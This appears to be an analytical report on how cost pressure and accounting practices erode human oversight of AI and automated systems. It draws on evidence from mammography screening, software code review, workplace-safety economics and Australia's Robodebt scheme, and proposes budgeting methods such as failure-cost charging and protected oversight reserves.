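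READY sends answers below a chosen confidence level to a person and accepts the rest. The researchers used half the cases to find the level that met a reliability target with the least review. They then fixed that level and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the lower end of its confidence range reached the target. The calculation is

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × reviewers' success rate)

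Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of cases correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. For the models to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted whether its answers were right. Applying the formula to the published results shows that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted answers were correct, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

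Differences in review rates can also have less meaningful causes. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on their own, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether it was right. Yet Qwen needed a review rate of 61.9%, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because it could reach the target only at a confidence level that greatly overshot it. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across a range of targets.

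No human reviewers took part. The researchers assumed that a reviewer would resolve 90% of cases correctly, so no system could reach a target above 90%. At a 76% target, GPT-5.4 would fail to qualify if reviewers resolved less than about 80% of cases correctly, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify with a reviewer success rate as low as 68%.

People may do worse than 90% on cases that are hard for an AI system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) analyses 122 questions that researchers passed to people because an AI model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76 of them. On these, showing people the model's two leading answers did not help meaningfully, and people who saw the model's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Asking reviewers to answer before they see the AI's answer might help, but would take longer.

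### Fewer readings of mammograms

A Swedish trial tested this kind of selective review on about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as usual. In the other group, AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of the low-risk ones and two read the high-risk ones. Gommers and colleagues reported in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with no more false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced reading work by 44%, a figure that the survey *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* repeats.

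Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the patient, so detecting more of them is not always a benefit. The trial therefore also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings, which include those that readers had missed. These were 12% less common with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The result is strong evidence that hospitals can cut this reading without missing more cancers, but it doesn't establish that fewer women will die.

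The financial saving may be much smaller than a 44% cut in readings suggests. The Norwegian study *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* found that reading a screening mammogram takes only 30 to 60 seconds. A programme that screens 50,000 women and reads each mammogram twice needs 100,000 readings. Cutting 44,000 of them would save about 370 to 730 hours, less than half of one radiologist's working year. The study concluded that even halving screen-reading would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because they spend much of their time on other work. A hospital that booked 44% of its radiologists' salaries as saved would therefore greatly overstate the saving.

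### Twice as many code changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, output per developer had nearly doubled and AI was writing about 90% of changes. Human review had also changed, and the share of changes that undid earlier ones (reverts) had fallen slightly.

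| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

People were nevertheless doing more reviewing in total. The number of changes grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers 1.5 times. If both sets of figures use the same starting point, reviewers commented on about 1.7 times as many changes. But the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. An oversight budget can therefore grow every year and still pay for less checking of each output.

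The steady revert rate suggests that the new arrangement worked, and the AI reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for, although a revert happens only after somebody notices a problem. The researchers also checked whether developers were more likely to submit fixes soon after an AI-written change, and found no sign that they were. They point out that both measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. They rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one. The company was also unusually well prepared, with unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

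Human review is also becoming less thorough elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of changes made without AI throughout the period, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per line of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes. Overwork among reviewers could explain the fall in comments on changes made without AI, but cleaner AI code could not.

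### What made some cuts safer, and who has varied the budget

The mammography trial is the best evidence for a safe cut in human review because its researchers could count cancers that no reader had noticed. Many missed cancers cause symptoms before the next screening, and doctors then diagnose them. The software company had no such record of the defects its reviewers missed. In the programming and browser-agent experiments, people failed to catch errors that looked plausible and gave no obvious sign of being wrong, and they could not use their confidence to judge when to check more carefully.

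The hospitals also withdrew second readings mainly from low-risk images, whereas giving every reviewer less time or replacing experts with beginners weakens checks on the riskiest cases too. A company that wants to stop checking some cases needs a large sample to justify it. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes five minutes to find and 600 minutes to sort out if it is missed, so checking is worthwhile if at least about 0.85% of outputs contain an error. To be 95% confident that the rate is below that, the company would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors.

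None of these experiments gave similar review teams different budgets and then counted the errors that reached users. The closest evidence comes from patent offices and involves no AI. According to research cited in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), when a promotion reduces the hours an examiner has for each application, the examiner searches less and grants more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid. The examiners were making real decisions under time limits, although a promotion may change their work in other ways too.

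A company with several review teams could run the missing experiment by randomly giving some teams a smaller budget, letting their managers decide how to make the cut, and mixing outputs with known errors into every team's work. About 350 planted errors in each group would usually be enough to reveal a fall in the detection rate from 70% to 60%, though the company would need more if only a few reviewers handled them. To test the claim about bookkeeping, it could keep total funding the same, charge wages to head office instead of the local manager for half the teams, and see which managers asked to cut reviewers.

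## Evidence from older industries and government on cost pressure and safety

The AI cases so far show companies reducing checks but seldom show why, because outsiders rarely see the budgets. Few of the companies count the people their systems harm. Older industries keep better records. US law requires many employers to log serious injuries, and listed companies publish their profits every quarter, so researchers can compare thousands of workplaces and see whether injuries rise when managers are under pressure to cut costs. An Australian public inquiry into automated decisions obtained the budget papers and the warnings officials received.

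### Injuries at companies that just meet profit forecasts

Stock analysts forecast a company's profit per share, and investors may react badly to even a small miss. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) gives the example of eBay, whose share price fell 22% when it missed a forecast by one cent. A manager who is a cent short near the end of a quarter has a strong reason to find savings quickly. At a company with 100 million shares, cutting $1 million from training and supervision raises pre-tax profit by one cent per share.

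In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) tested whether this pressure leads to injuries. They matched injury records that workplaces sent to the US safety regulator between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' accounts. After excluding financial firms and regulated industries, they had more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 868 companies. They treated companies that met the forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents a share, as the ones under the most pressure.

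Injury rates were about 12% higher at companies under pressure over quarterly earnings than at other companies. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5% to 15%, with medians of 4.24 injuries per 100 employees at the companies under pressure and 3.69 at the others. In a workplace with 350 employees, that means about two more injuries a year than the usual 13. The yearly count often varies by more than that by chance, so a site manager would probably never notice the effect.

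Caskey and Ozel propose that at companies under pressure, employees work faster or longer and managers spend less on safety. At these companies, 10% more output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries. Injuries also rose when discretionary spending fell by an unusual amount. The spending result is only indirect evidence of safety cuts, because companies report safety spending as part of a much larger total for selling and administration.

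The effect was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raised employers' insurance costs more, and at companies that depended on government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers may therefore cut less when injuries cost the company money or when somebody can object.

The main weakness is that companies do not end up just above a forecast at random. A rush of orders could lift profit to the forecast and also make the factory floor more dangerous, without any cut in safety spending. The comparison group also includes companies that just missed their forecasts, which had probably been under similar pressure. If so, the study may partly measure what companies did to reach the target rather than the effect of having a target.

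These results come closer than any of the AI cases to testing whether bookkeeping causes cuts, because a company one cent short of a forecast may have plenty of cash, so the pressure comes from a reported figure. A direct test would compare companies that expensed safety spending with companies that capitalised it, which Caskey and Ozel did not do.

### Injuries when companies are short of cash

A company that runs out of money may cut safety no matter how its accountants record the spending. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) studied this in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, using government survey data from 2002 to 2009. Their sample had 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies.

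They first compared each workplace with itself in other years. When the parent company's debt rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), or about 22% of its assets, the injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6% of the average. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injury rates were not related to the company's later debt, so injuries probably weren't driving the borrowing. How much cash a company held or earned made no detectable difference in this comparison.

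Companies in debt may differ from others in many ways, such as having worse managers. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked for events that changed how much cash some companies had for reasons unrelated to safety. They compared workplaces those companies owned with similar workplaces whose owners were unaffected.

| Event | Companies affected | Change in injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad | Those with foreign profits | 8.7% fewer |
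| The 2008 credit crisis | Those with large debts falling due | 11.9% more |
| Rising oil prices | Oil producers, at their non-oil workplaces | 8.4% fewer |

These percentages are estimates for a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow. Cohn and Wardlaw calculate that the tax holiday and the crisis each changed cash flow by less than a third of that, so the differences they observed were only about 2% and 3%.

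The three tests vary in quality. Injury rates in the two groups of workplaces were already moving differently before the crisis, and the oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies. The tax holiday is the cleanest comparison, though its effect was no longer statistically significant in one of two models when the researchers matched workplaces within the same industry. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that any other explanation would have to account for the same pattern in three unrelated events. Together, the tests make cash shortages a likely cause of some injuries, but the size of the effect remains uncertain.

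They could not observe the safety cuts directly either, because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety. Much of this spending is staff time for training, supervision and audits. Safety managers repeatedly told them that budget limits were an important obstacle.

### Recalls, lost baggage and busy mines

Researchers have found similar patterns with other pressures and other kinds of harm.

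| Pressure | Outcome | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Investors betting that the share price will fall | Injury rate 10% higher | UCLA Anderson Review |
| Just meeting a profit forecast | Wage theft, such as unpaid overtime, nearly 14% more likely | UCLA Anderson Review |
| Profit close to the forecast | Releases of toxic substances 15% higher | UCLA Anderson Review |
| More debt | Product recalls more likely | Cohn and Wardlaw |
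| Financial distress at airlines | More mishandled baggage and fewer punctual arrivals | Cohn and Wardlaw |

The recall and airline results are especially relevant to AI because the people affected are customers rather than employees, and they may not know that the company has removed a safety check. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsens after a company breaks a loan condition and its creditors press for lower costs. These studies are not all independent, because several use Caskey and Ozel's method of identifying companies under pressure and so share its weaknesses.

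Work can become less safe even when companies have more money. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines, which can't individually control the world prices of their metals. When the price of a mine's metal rose, injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially, because every hour spent on safety now cost more in lost production. Injuries fell when a mine's owner gained cash but the value of the mine's output stayed the same. Uber's decision to put one operator in each test car instead of two resembles the mines' response to higher prices, since Uber's stated aim was to run more cars.

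Attention from investors can improve safety as well as harm it. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, and more discussion of safety in those companies' calls with investors. Evidence from private-equity takeovers suggests that the harm comes from pressure to meet forecasts. According to UCLA Anderson Review, safety improves in the two years after such a takeover, when the company no longer has to meet quarterly forecasts, though the new owners may also want a clean safety record before they sell.

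It is unclear whether poor safety eventually costs companies money. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs a company about $99,000 in lost value, which would make many safety cuts a mistake even for shareholders. But a study of 25 years of Oregon records found that safer organisations were less likely to survive, according to Fisher College of Business' *Worker safety negatively relates to organizational survival, study finds*. The researchers had mostly expected the opposite. If the Oregon result is right, competition may not correct underspending on safety, and there is little reason to expect it to do so for human oversight of AI.

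### Robodebt: booking a saving that depended on removing people

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used Robodebt, an automated system without AI, to reclaim welfare payments. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported on it in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview of the commission's findings.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office had totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided each total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income the person had declared, it treated the difference as a sign of overpayment. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. If her employer reports A$26,000 for the full year, averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight. She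 then appears to owe money for months when she truthfully declared no income.

The department that ran welfare payments had compared its records with tax data for years, but used any mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Each year, staff reviewed the roughly 20,000 files most likely to involve large overpayments. An officer checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Robodebt passed this work to the recipients, who had to go online and disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would use the website.

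The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken 43 years to review at the old pace of 20,000 a year. It forecast gross savings of A$1.1 billion, or about A$1,270 a case. That May, the government's budget included a package of welfare measures expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The forecast treated mismatches as debts and did not account for the likelihood that the earlier reviews had already found most of the money.

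Labour costs alone do not explain why the department removed the human checks. If a review took five hours and staff cost A$60 an hour, reviewing every case would have cost about A$260 million, less than a quarter of the forecast saving. But the department would have needed roughly 2,500 people for a year, and they would have found that many of the debts did not exist, which would have reduced the booked saving by more than the cost of the reviews.

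Officials had received clear warnings. In November 2014, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, wrote that averaging "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. The department's lawyers raised the same concern. In February 2015, a briefing told ministers that the plan would require a change in the law. The proposal submitted to Cabinet a month later said no change was necessary and did not mention averaging.

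The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) finds that one senior official intentionally misled colleagues while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared four other people, including the minister who approved the plan's development. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of an honest undercount, because the missing information would have threatened the proposal.

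### What happened without the checks

In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department still launched the online system nationally in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had once reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. Newspapers reported debt notices arriving at Christmas and a young man's suicide.

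Some outside checks still existed, but they did not stop the scheme. Members of the appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove that a person owed anything. The department complied in those cases but kept using averaging in the others.

The government ended up paying for human work again. The online system worked so badly that the department brought in large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries. AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations* reports that a later government created thousands of permanent jobs to put the "human" back into human services.

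In 2019 the government conceded in court that averaging could not establish a debt. It then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* quotes the Royal Commission's estimate that the scheme cost A$971 million to run and wind back, or A$565 million net of savings. The savings were therefore about A$406 million, far below the forecast.

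The government also paid A$112 million in compensation, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, and later agreed to pay another A$548.5 million. *Government to Pay $548.5 Million in New RoboDebt Settlement, Largest in Australian...* (theregisterau) puts all compensation and repayments at more than A$2.4 billion. The refunds and the two payments total only about A$1.4 billion, so the larger figure probably includes cancelled debts.

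Robodebt is strong evidence that the work remained, that the budget left much of it out and that people suffered when the checks disappeared, but it is weaker evidence that bookkeeping was the cause. The savings forecast gave officials a reason to avoid human involvement, but ministers also wanted to look tough on welfare, and the calculation was unlawful. The department could have prevented most of the harm without hiring anyone by refusing to raise a debt until it had evidence of fortnightly earnings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did treat the forecast as part of the problem. It recommended that departments document the assumptions behind such savings and give them to the finance department to test.

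### How far the results carry over to AI

Spending on safety and on AI oversight goes largely to staff time, rarely has its own line in the accounts, and prevents losses that may come much later or fall on somebody else. So a manager who needs to raise this quarter's profit has the same reason to cut either. But the 12% difference in injuries comes from factories, warehouses and shops, and nobody can use it to predict how many more errors an AI system's users will suffer.

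Cost pressure could affect AI oversight more than workplace safety because the resulting harm is recorded less often. Employers covered by US safety law must log any injury that leads to time off work or to medical treatment beyond first aid. Some self-driving companies have to report crashes, but most businesses have no duty to record when an AI system wrongly refuses a refund or gives a misleading answer. Caskey and Ozel found smaller increases in injuries where injuries cost employers more. If cost and visibility restrain managers, AI oversight has less protection than workplace safety.

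Incomplete complaint records could also hide a large effect. Suppose a company dismisses half its reviewers and complaint handlers, and harmful errors rise from 1,000 to 1,300 a month. If the share of victims who manage to register a complaint falls from 10% to 7%, recorded complaints fall from 100 to 91. A researcher using those records would conclude that the cut had made the service slightly safer.

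Cost pressure may harm safety less in AI systems than in factories. Part of the rise in injuries probably comes from people doing physical work too fast, which has no direct equivalent in software. A better model can reduce errors in the same year that a company cuts its reviewers, while a factory rarely becomes safer so quickly. Software can also record every decision, so a company that suspects a problem can have people recheck past decisions and compensate anyone who was harmed.

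Researchers who want to repeat these studies with AI would need to measure errors rather than compliance. Cohn and Wardlaw discuss an earlier study that found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, apparently the opposite of their own result. They point out that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking any rule that inspectors check. Similarly, a company could follow a rule that a person must approve every AI decision and still cut spending on oversight in ways that let more errors through.

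Robodebt's errors were unusually easy to find once anyone looked, because the same faulty calculation applied to everyone and each victim received a letter naming a sum of money. The government could later identify about 381,000 people and repay them. An AI system's mistakes may follow no simple rule, and a job applicant whom it wrongly ranks 200th may receive only a rejection and have no reason to suspect a mistake.

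## Internal accounting methods that would protect an oversight budget

Robodebt's budget recorded an untested saving and did not set it against the cost of wrongful debts. An organisation can correct both faults in its internal budget, which managers can divide however they like because FASB and the IASB govern only the accounts a company publishes. Five methods could protect oversight better, though companies have barely tried most of them on AI.

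| Method | What it changes | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-of-quality accounts | Managers see checking and failure costs together | Proposal, though factories have used them for decades |
| Activity-based costing | Each system carries the cost of the staff time it causes | Tried in a hospital case study |
| Life-cycle business case | Oversight has its own line, and savings wait for measurement | Some cases cost oversight separately, but the waiting rule is a proposal |
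| Failure-cost charging | A department that cuts review pays for the extra errors | Proposal |
| Protected reserve | Someone outside the product team controls the money | Proposal |

### Cost-of-quality accounts

Cost-of-quality accounts show in one statement what a company spends on preventing errors, checking for them and dealing with the failures that remain. Joseph Juran, Armand Feigenbaum and other American quality specialists developed the idea for factories in the 1950s. For a refund system, the salary of the analyst who finds out why the software misreads the refund policy is a prevention cost, the reviewers' pay is a checking cost, and compensation for wronged customers is a failure cost.

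The result depends on whose failures the statement includes. Suppose the company in the earlier refund example bears half of each $200 loss and now reviews a random 10% of cases instead of all of them.

| | 100% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | $1.00m | $0.10m |
| Failure cost to the company | $0.20m | $0.92m |
| **Total for the company** | **$1.20m** | **$1.02m** |
| Failure cost to customers | $0.20m | $0.92m |
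| **Total including customers** | **$1.40m** | **$1.94m** |

A statement that covers only the company's own costs would support the cut, which saves $180,000. Once customers' losses are included, the cut causes a net loss of $540,000. These accounts therefore protect oversight only if the company bears most of the loss or chooses to count its customers' losses.

*A review of research on cost of quality models and best practices* (Schiffauerova and Thomson, 2006) found that companies using cost-of-quality accounts had reduced their quality costs and improved quality for customers, but that most quality programmes did not use these accounts. Companies that succeeded may be more willing to publish their results, so the average user may gain less than these findings suggest.

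Better quality does not always require more checking. *Exploratory evidence on the behavior of quality costs* (Ittner, 1996) found that most of 49 manufacturing units kept reducing their failure costs while their reported spending on prevention and checking stayed level or fell. The same result would be good for an AI system, but it makes quality-cost accounts a poor argument for keeping a fixed number of reviewers.

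Checking may matter most where quality is poor. Carr and Ponemon studied 47 pulp and paper mills over four years. According to a summary by Sisto (2003), spending on prevention and checking helped reduce the cost of faults that reached customers, especially at mills with poor quality, but was not significantly linked to the cost of faults found inside the mill. Chopra and Garg (2011), in *Behavior patterns of quality cost categories*, also found that failure costs tended to fall as prevention and checking rose. These studies show how the costs move together, but they do not test whether managers who see the accounts cut fewer useful checks than managers who don't.

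A manager can also make the statement look better by leaving failures out. He could, for example, record compensation as a goodwill payment, or count a wrongly denied refund only when the customer complains. To prevent this, someone outside the department would have to estimate the errors from a random sample of finished decisions.

### Activity-based costing

Activity-based costing charges each product or system for the work it causes, even when another department employs the people who do it. The time-driven version needs only two figures for each activity: how many minutes it takes and how much a minute of staff time costs. Suppose the retailer's warehouse manager spends three hours a week, 50 weeks a year, sorting out deliveries that the chatbot rebooked wrongly. If her time costs $40 an hour, the method adds $6,000 a year to the chatbot's cost.

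Leaving out a shared support team can hide a much larger cost. *Paying for clinical AI* (Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a health system that gave more than 2,400 clinicians an AI tool for writing up consultations, with no apparent added cost per user. Ten people handled installation, training, user support and troubleshooting. If each cost $120,000 a year, their work would add about $500 a year per clinician, which would not appear on any supplier's invoice.

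An organization can trace the running costs of its software almost automatically. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines Scout, an AI tool that answers questions about patients' records at Duke University's hospitals. A typical search of a patient's whole history cost $1.51 in model fees, compared with $0.13 for the last 30 days. Duke has since replaced the unlimited search with a two-year window.

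People's time is harder to trace because much of it is never recorded. Scout's users first had to take a course of about 11 minutes, so the 1,768 people who started in the first 29 days after the main launch spent about 324 hours on it in total. A company could ask staff to log such time for one week each quarter, which would burden them less than constant timesheets. To track the time of a supplier's reviewers, it would need a contract that requires the supplier to report their hours.

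*FLARE* (2026) applies time-driven costing to an AI system that looks for blocked brain arteries in stroke patients' scans. It combines the costs of developing and running the AI with the cost of the existing stroke service, and uses ranges where exact figures are unavailable. The case study shows that the method can work for an AI system, but the study is an early assessment and does not test whether the method protects budgets.

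Managers can defeat activity-based costing by discouraging staff from logging review time, or by classing review as training or general administration. Even accurate figures can put oversight at risk, because they show what it costs but not what it prevents. Reviewers whose wages were once spread over five budgets may become an obvious $1 million target for cuts. A company that adopts the method should therefore report failure costs beside review costs.

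### A business case that waits before booking the saving

A life-cycle business case covers a system's costs from purchase to shutdown. To protect oversight, it needs a separate budget line for oversight work and a rule that the finance department books no saving until someone has measured how much human work remains in normal use. Under that rule, the retailer that expected its chatbot to save $1.2 million a year would leave the support budget unchanged at first. Once it found that it still needed eight of the 40 people, it would book a saving of $840,000.

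Keeping everyone on while waiting costs money. Six months' pay for the 32 people the retailer doesn't need comes to $720,000. If it kept only 20 of the 40 while it measured the work, 12 would turn out to be surplus, at a cost of $270,000. The rule is therefore better suited to systems whose residual work is hard to predict than to those a company has already run elsewhere.

Some business cases itemise the human work. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients* covers a model that warns doctors which cancer patients are likely to need urgent care. The budget for the model includes a quarter of a nurse's post to handle alerts and educate patients, plus annual technical audits, software updates and training. These were estimates, because the system was not yet in use.

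Economic evaluations of medical AI often omit implementation and operating costs. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, cite a review of 117 such evaluations, of which only 28% reported implementation costs and 57% operating costs. Even the reported figures may be little more than guesses. *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence* assumes an implementation cost of about $890 per intensive-care admission, a figure that came from the system's developer rather than a hospital's itemised accounts.

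Wang and Wang distinguish between the work people do, the value of their time, and the money a hospital spends or saves. An AI system that drafts nurses' handover notes saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours a month across three Taiwanese hospitals. The evaluation put a value on those hours but did not present it as a budget saving. Freed time saves money only if the hospital can reduce overtime or staffing, or use the time for other work it needs.

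A life-cycle case also has to cover shutting the system down. A government hospital in Southeast Asia launched an information chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it in February 2025 because few people used it and other systems did much the same job. Staff updated its content on top of their normal duties while it ran. Withdrawing a system can create more work, such as moving data and retraining staff.

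A manager could get around the waiting rule by measuring during a quiet month, or during a pilot in which enthusiastic volunteers fix problems unpaid. The measurement should therefore include a busy period and ordinary staff. The finance department should also test the assumptions, as the Robodebt Royal Commission recommended for government savings.

### What hospitals spend on checking their models

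Hospitals provide some of the best evidence of what an oversight budget should cover. In January 2025, KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money* reported that Stanford had needed 115 hours over eight to ten months to audit two models for reliability and fairness. The models predict which patients may die within about a year, so staff can talk with those patients about their wishes.

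The full audit took about three times as long. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, explain that 115 hours was the average for three parts of the health system:

| | First audit | Estimate for a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 145 hours | 100 hours |
| Cancer wards | 88 hours | 43 hours |
| General hospital medicine | 111 hours | 81 hours |
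| **Total** | **344 hours** | **224 hours** |

Processing and analysing the data took an average of 48 hours. When the auditors had to ask other doctors for their judgments, making the requests took about 24 hours, and organising chocolates as a reward for answering took another 24. The doctors needed far less time to answer, so a business case that allowed only for expert judgment would have left out most of the work.

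At $100 an hour, the first audit would cost $34,400 and a repeat $22,400. A large hospital could afford that, but might find it harder to wait eight to ten months for the results. In general hospital medicine, the audit found that a commercial model flagged 20% of the patients whom doctors considered at risk of dying within a year, while Stanford's own model flagged 69%, a difference that could change which model the hospital used. These figures measure agreement with doctors' expectations, because waiting to see who died would have taken much longer.

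The hours one hospital spends setting up a system are a poor guide to how many another will need. *Implementation of an adaptable semi-automated nonventilator hospital-acquired pneumonia (nvHAP) surveillance system* reports that Swiss hospitals spent between 55 and 437 hours setting up and testing software that selects records for staff to check for pneumonia. The mean was 198 hours, so a hospital that budgeted for the mean could have less than half the hours it needed.

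The work also has to be repeated. *Validation is not enough* followed four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months and found that their behaviour shifted with their operating conditions, even though the models and their intended use stayed the same. At the University of Pennsylvania, an algorithm that prompts doctors to discuss end-of-life care became seven percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the covid-19 pandemic. The lead author of the study that found this told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion.

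Continuing oversight does not always add work. In a German eye department that used AI to draft clinical notes, senior doctors kept reviewing the notes, and Wang and Wang report no significant increase in revisions compared with a control group. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, asked KFF Health News whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%. That figure was hypothetical and should not go into a budget as an estimate.

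### Charging a department for its errors

Under failure-cost charging, head office estimates the loss from errors that reach users and charges it to the department that decides how much to review. The refunds department in the three-ledger example paid for reviewers but not for errors, so it chose no review. The table shows its total bill at different charges and adds the option of reviewing only the riskiest tenth of decisions.

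| Charge per missed error | No review | Riskiest tenth | Full review | Department's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0.10m | $1.00m | No review |
| $100, the company's half of the loss | $1.00m | $0.62m | $1.20m | Riskiest tenth |
| $200, the whole loss | $2.00m | $1.14m | $1.40m | Riskiest tenth |

Either charge leads the manager to choose the option that is also cheapest for society. Without the risk score, the $100 charge would fail, because skipping review would still cost the department less than reviewing every case. Charging therefore works better when a department can direct its reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong.

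In this example, a rough guess at the cost of a failure is good enough. Reviewing the riskiest tenth costs $100,000 and stops 4,800 errors, so it is worthwhile at any charge above about $21 an error. Reviewing the rest costs $900,000 and stops another 3,200, so it is worthwhile only above about $281. Any charge between those figures leads to the same decision, which is to review only the riskiest tenth.

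Other decisions leave less room for error. *Valuing diagnostic AI* gives the example of an AI system that prevents five missed diagnoses and 27 false alarms per 1,000 cases and costs €12 a case. The paper values a missed diagnosis at €2,000 and a false alarm at €150, which makes the system worth buying. But if a missed diagnosis cost less than €1,590, the fee would exceed the benefit. A manager should therefore see this break-even figure as well as the estimate.

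Some losses have no sensible price. *RADE* (2026), a proposed way to compare AI systems, uses the formula

expected cost per request = running cost + (probability of failure 1 × its loss) + (probability of failure 2 × its loss) + …

This method counts a failure as a cost only if a company can price it. It sets a maximum probability for other failures, such as disclosing private data, so low running costs cannot make up for frequent privacy breaches.

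The charge also depends on an error count that the manager cannot influence. If head office relied on complaints, he could lower his bill by making it harder to complain. Auditors from outside the department could instead read a random 10,000 finished decisions a year, at a cost of about $10,000 if each takes as long as an ordinary review. Careful auditors would find about 50 errors if the department reviewed the riskiest tenth of decisions and about 100 if it reviewed none, a large enough difference to tell the two cases apart.

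The manager might still negotiate a lower charge for each error, or change jobs before the charges arrive. Head office could prevent him from escaping the charges by billing him for the expected loss as soon as he cuts the reviewers. He could also reduce errors by turning away difficult customers. *RADE* guards against this by giving no credit for requests that end without a correct result.

There seems to be no published case of a company charging a department in this way for an AI system's errors. Banks commonly charge lending departments for expected loan losses, but a bad loan appears in the bank's own books, while a customer's lost refund may not appear in the company's. Caskey and Ozel's study offers indirect support for such charges because it found that profit pressure raised workplace injuries less where injuries cost employers more.

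### A reserve that the product team cannot spend

A protected reserve is money for oversight that the product team cannot move to other work. The finance director sets it aside in the internal budget, and a risk officer or another manager outside the team decides how to spend it. This would keep spending decisions away from a manager whose bonus depends on reducing costs. Unlike a provision, the reserve would not appear in the published accounts.

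Wang and Wang ask who has protected time and authority to respond when monitoring finds a problem, and which budget pays for testing and repairs. An organization could settle both questions by setting aside a reserve for this work. Wang and Wang found little evidence in the studies they reviewed of what the work cost in practice.

Duke gave outsiders a role in approving Scout. From January to April 2026, the health system's information security office examined whether the tool could leak patients' data or produce harmful content. It found several weaknesses that the developers fixed before the wider launch. For instance, the office wanted an independently verifiable record of what users asked and what Scout answered. Such approval can delay a launch until a system is ready, whereas a reserve would pay for checks in the system's second and third years.

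A company also needs a rule for when to spend the reserve. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", the maximum number of failures per 1,000 requests, weighted and set according to the risk of the use. A credit-decision system and an internal search assistant would have different limits even if they ran on the same model. A company could require the reserve's controller to pay for more review or suspend the system whenever a random sample showed failures above the limit.

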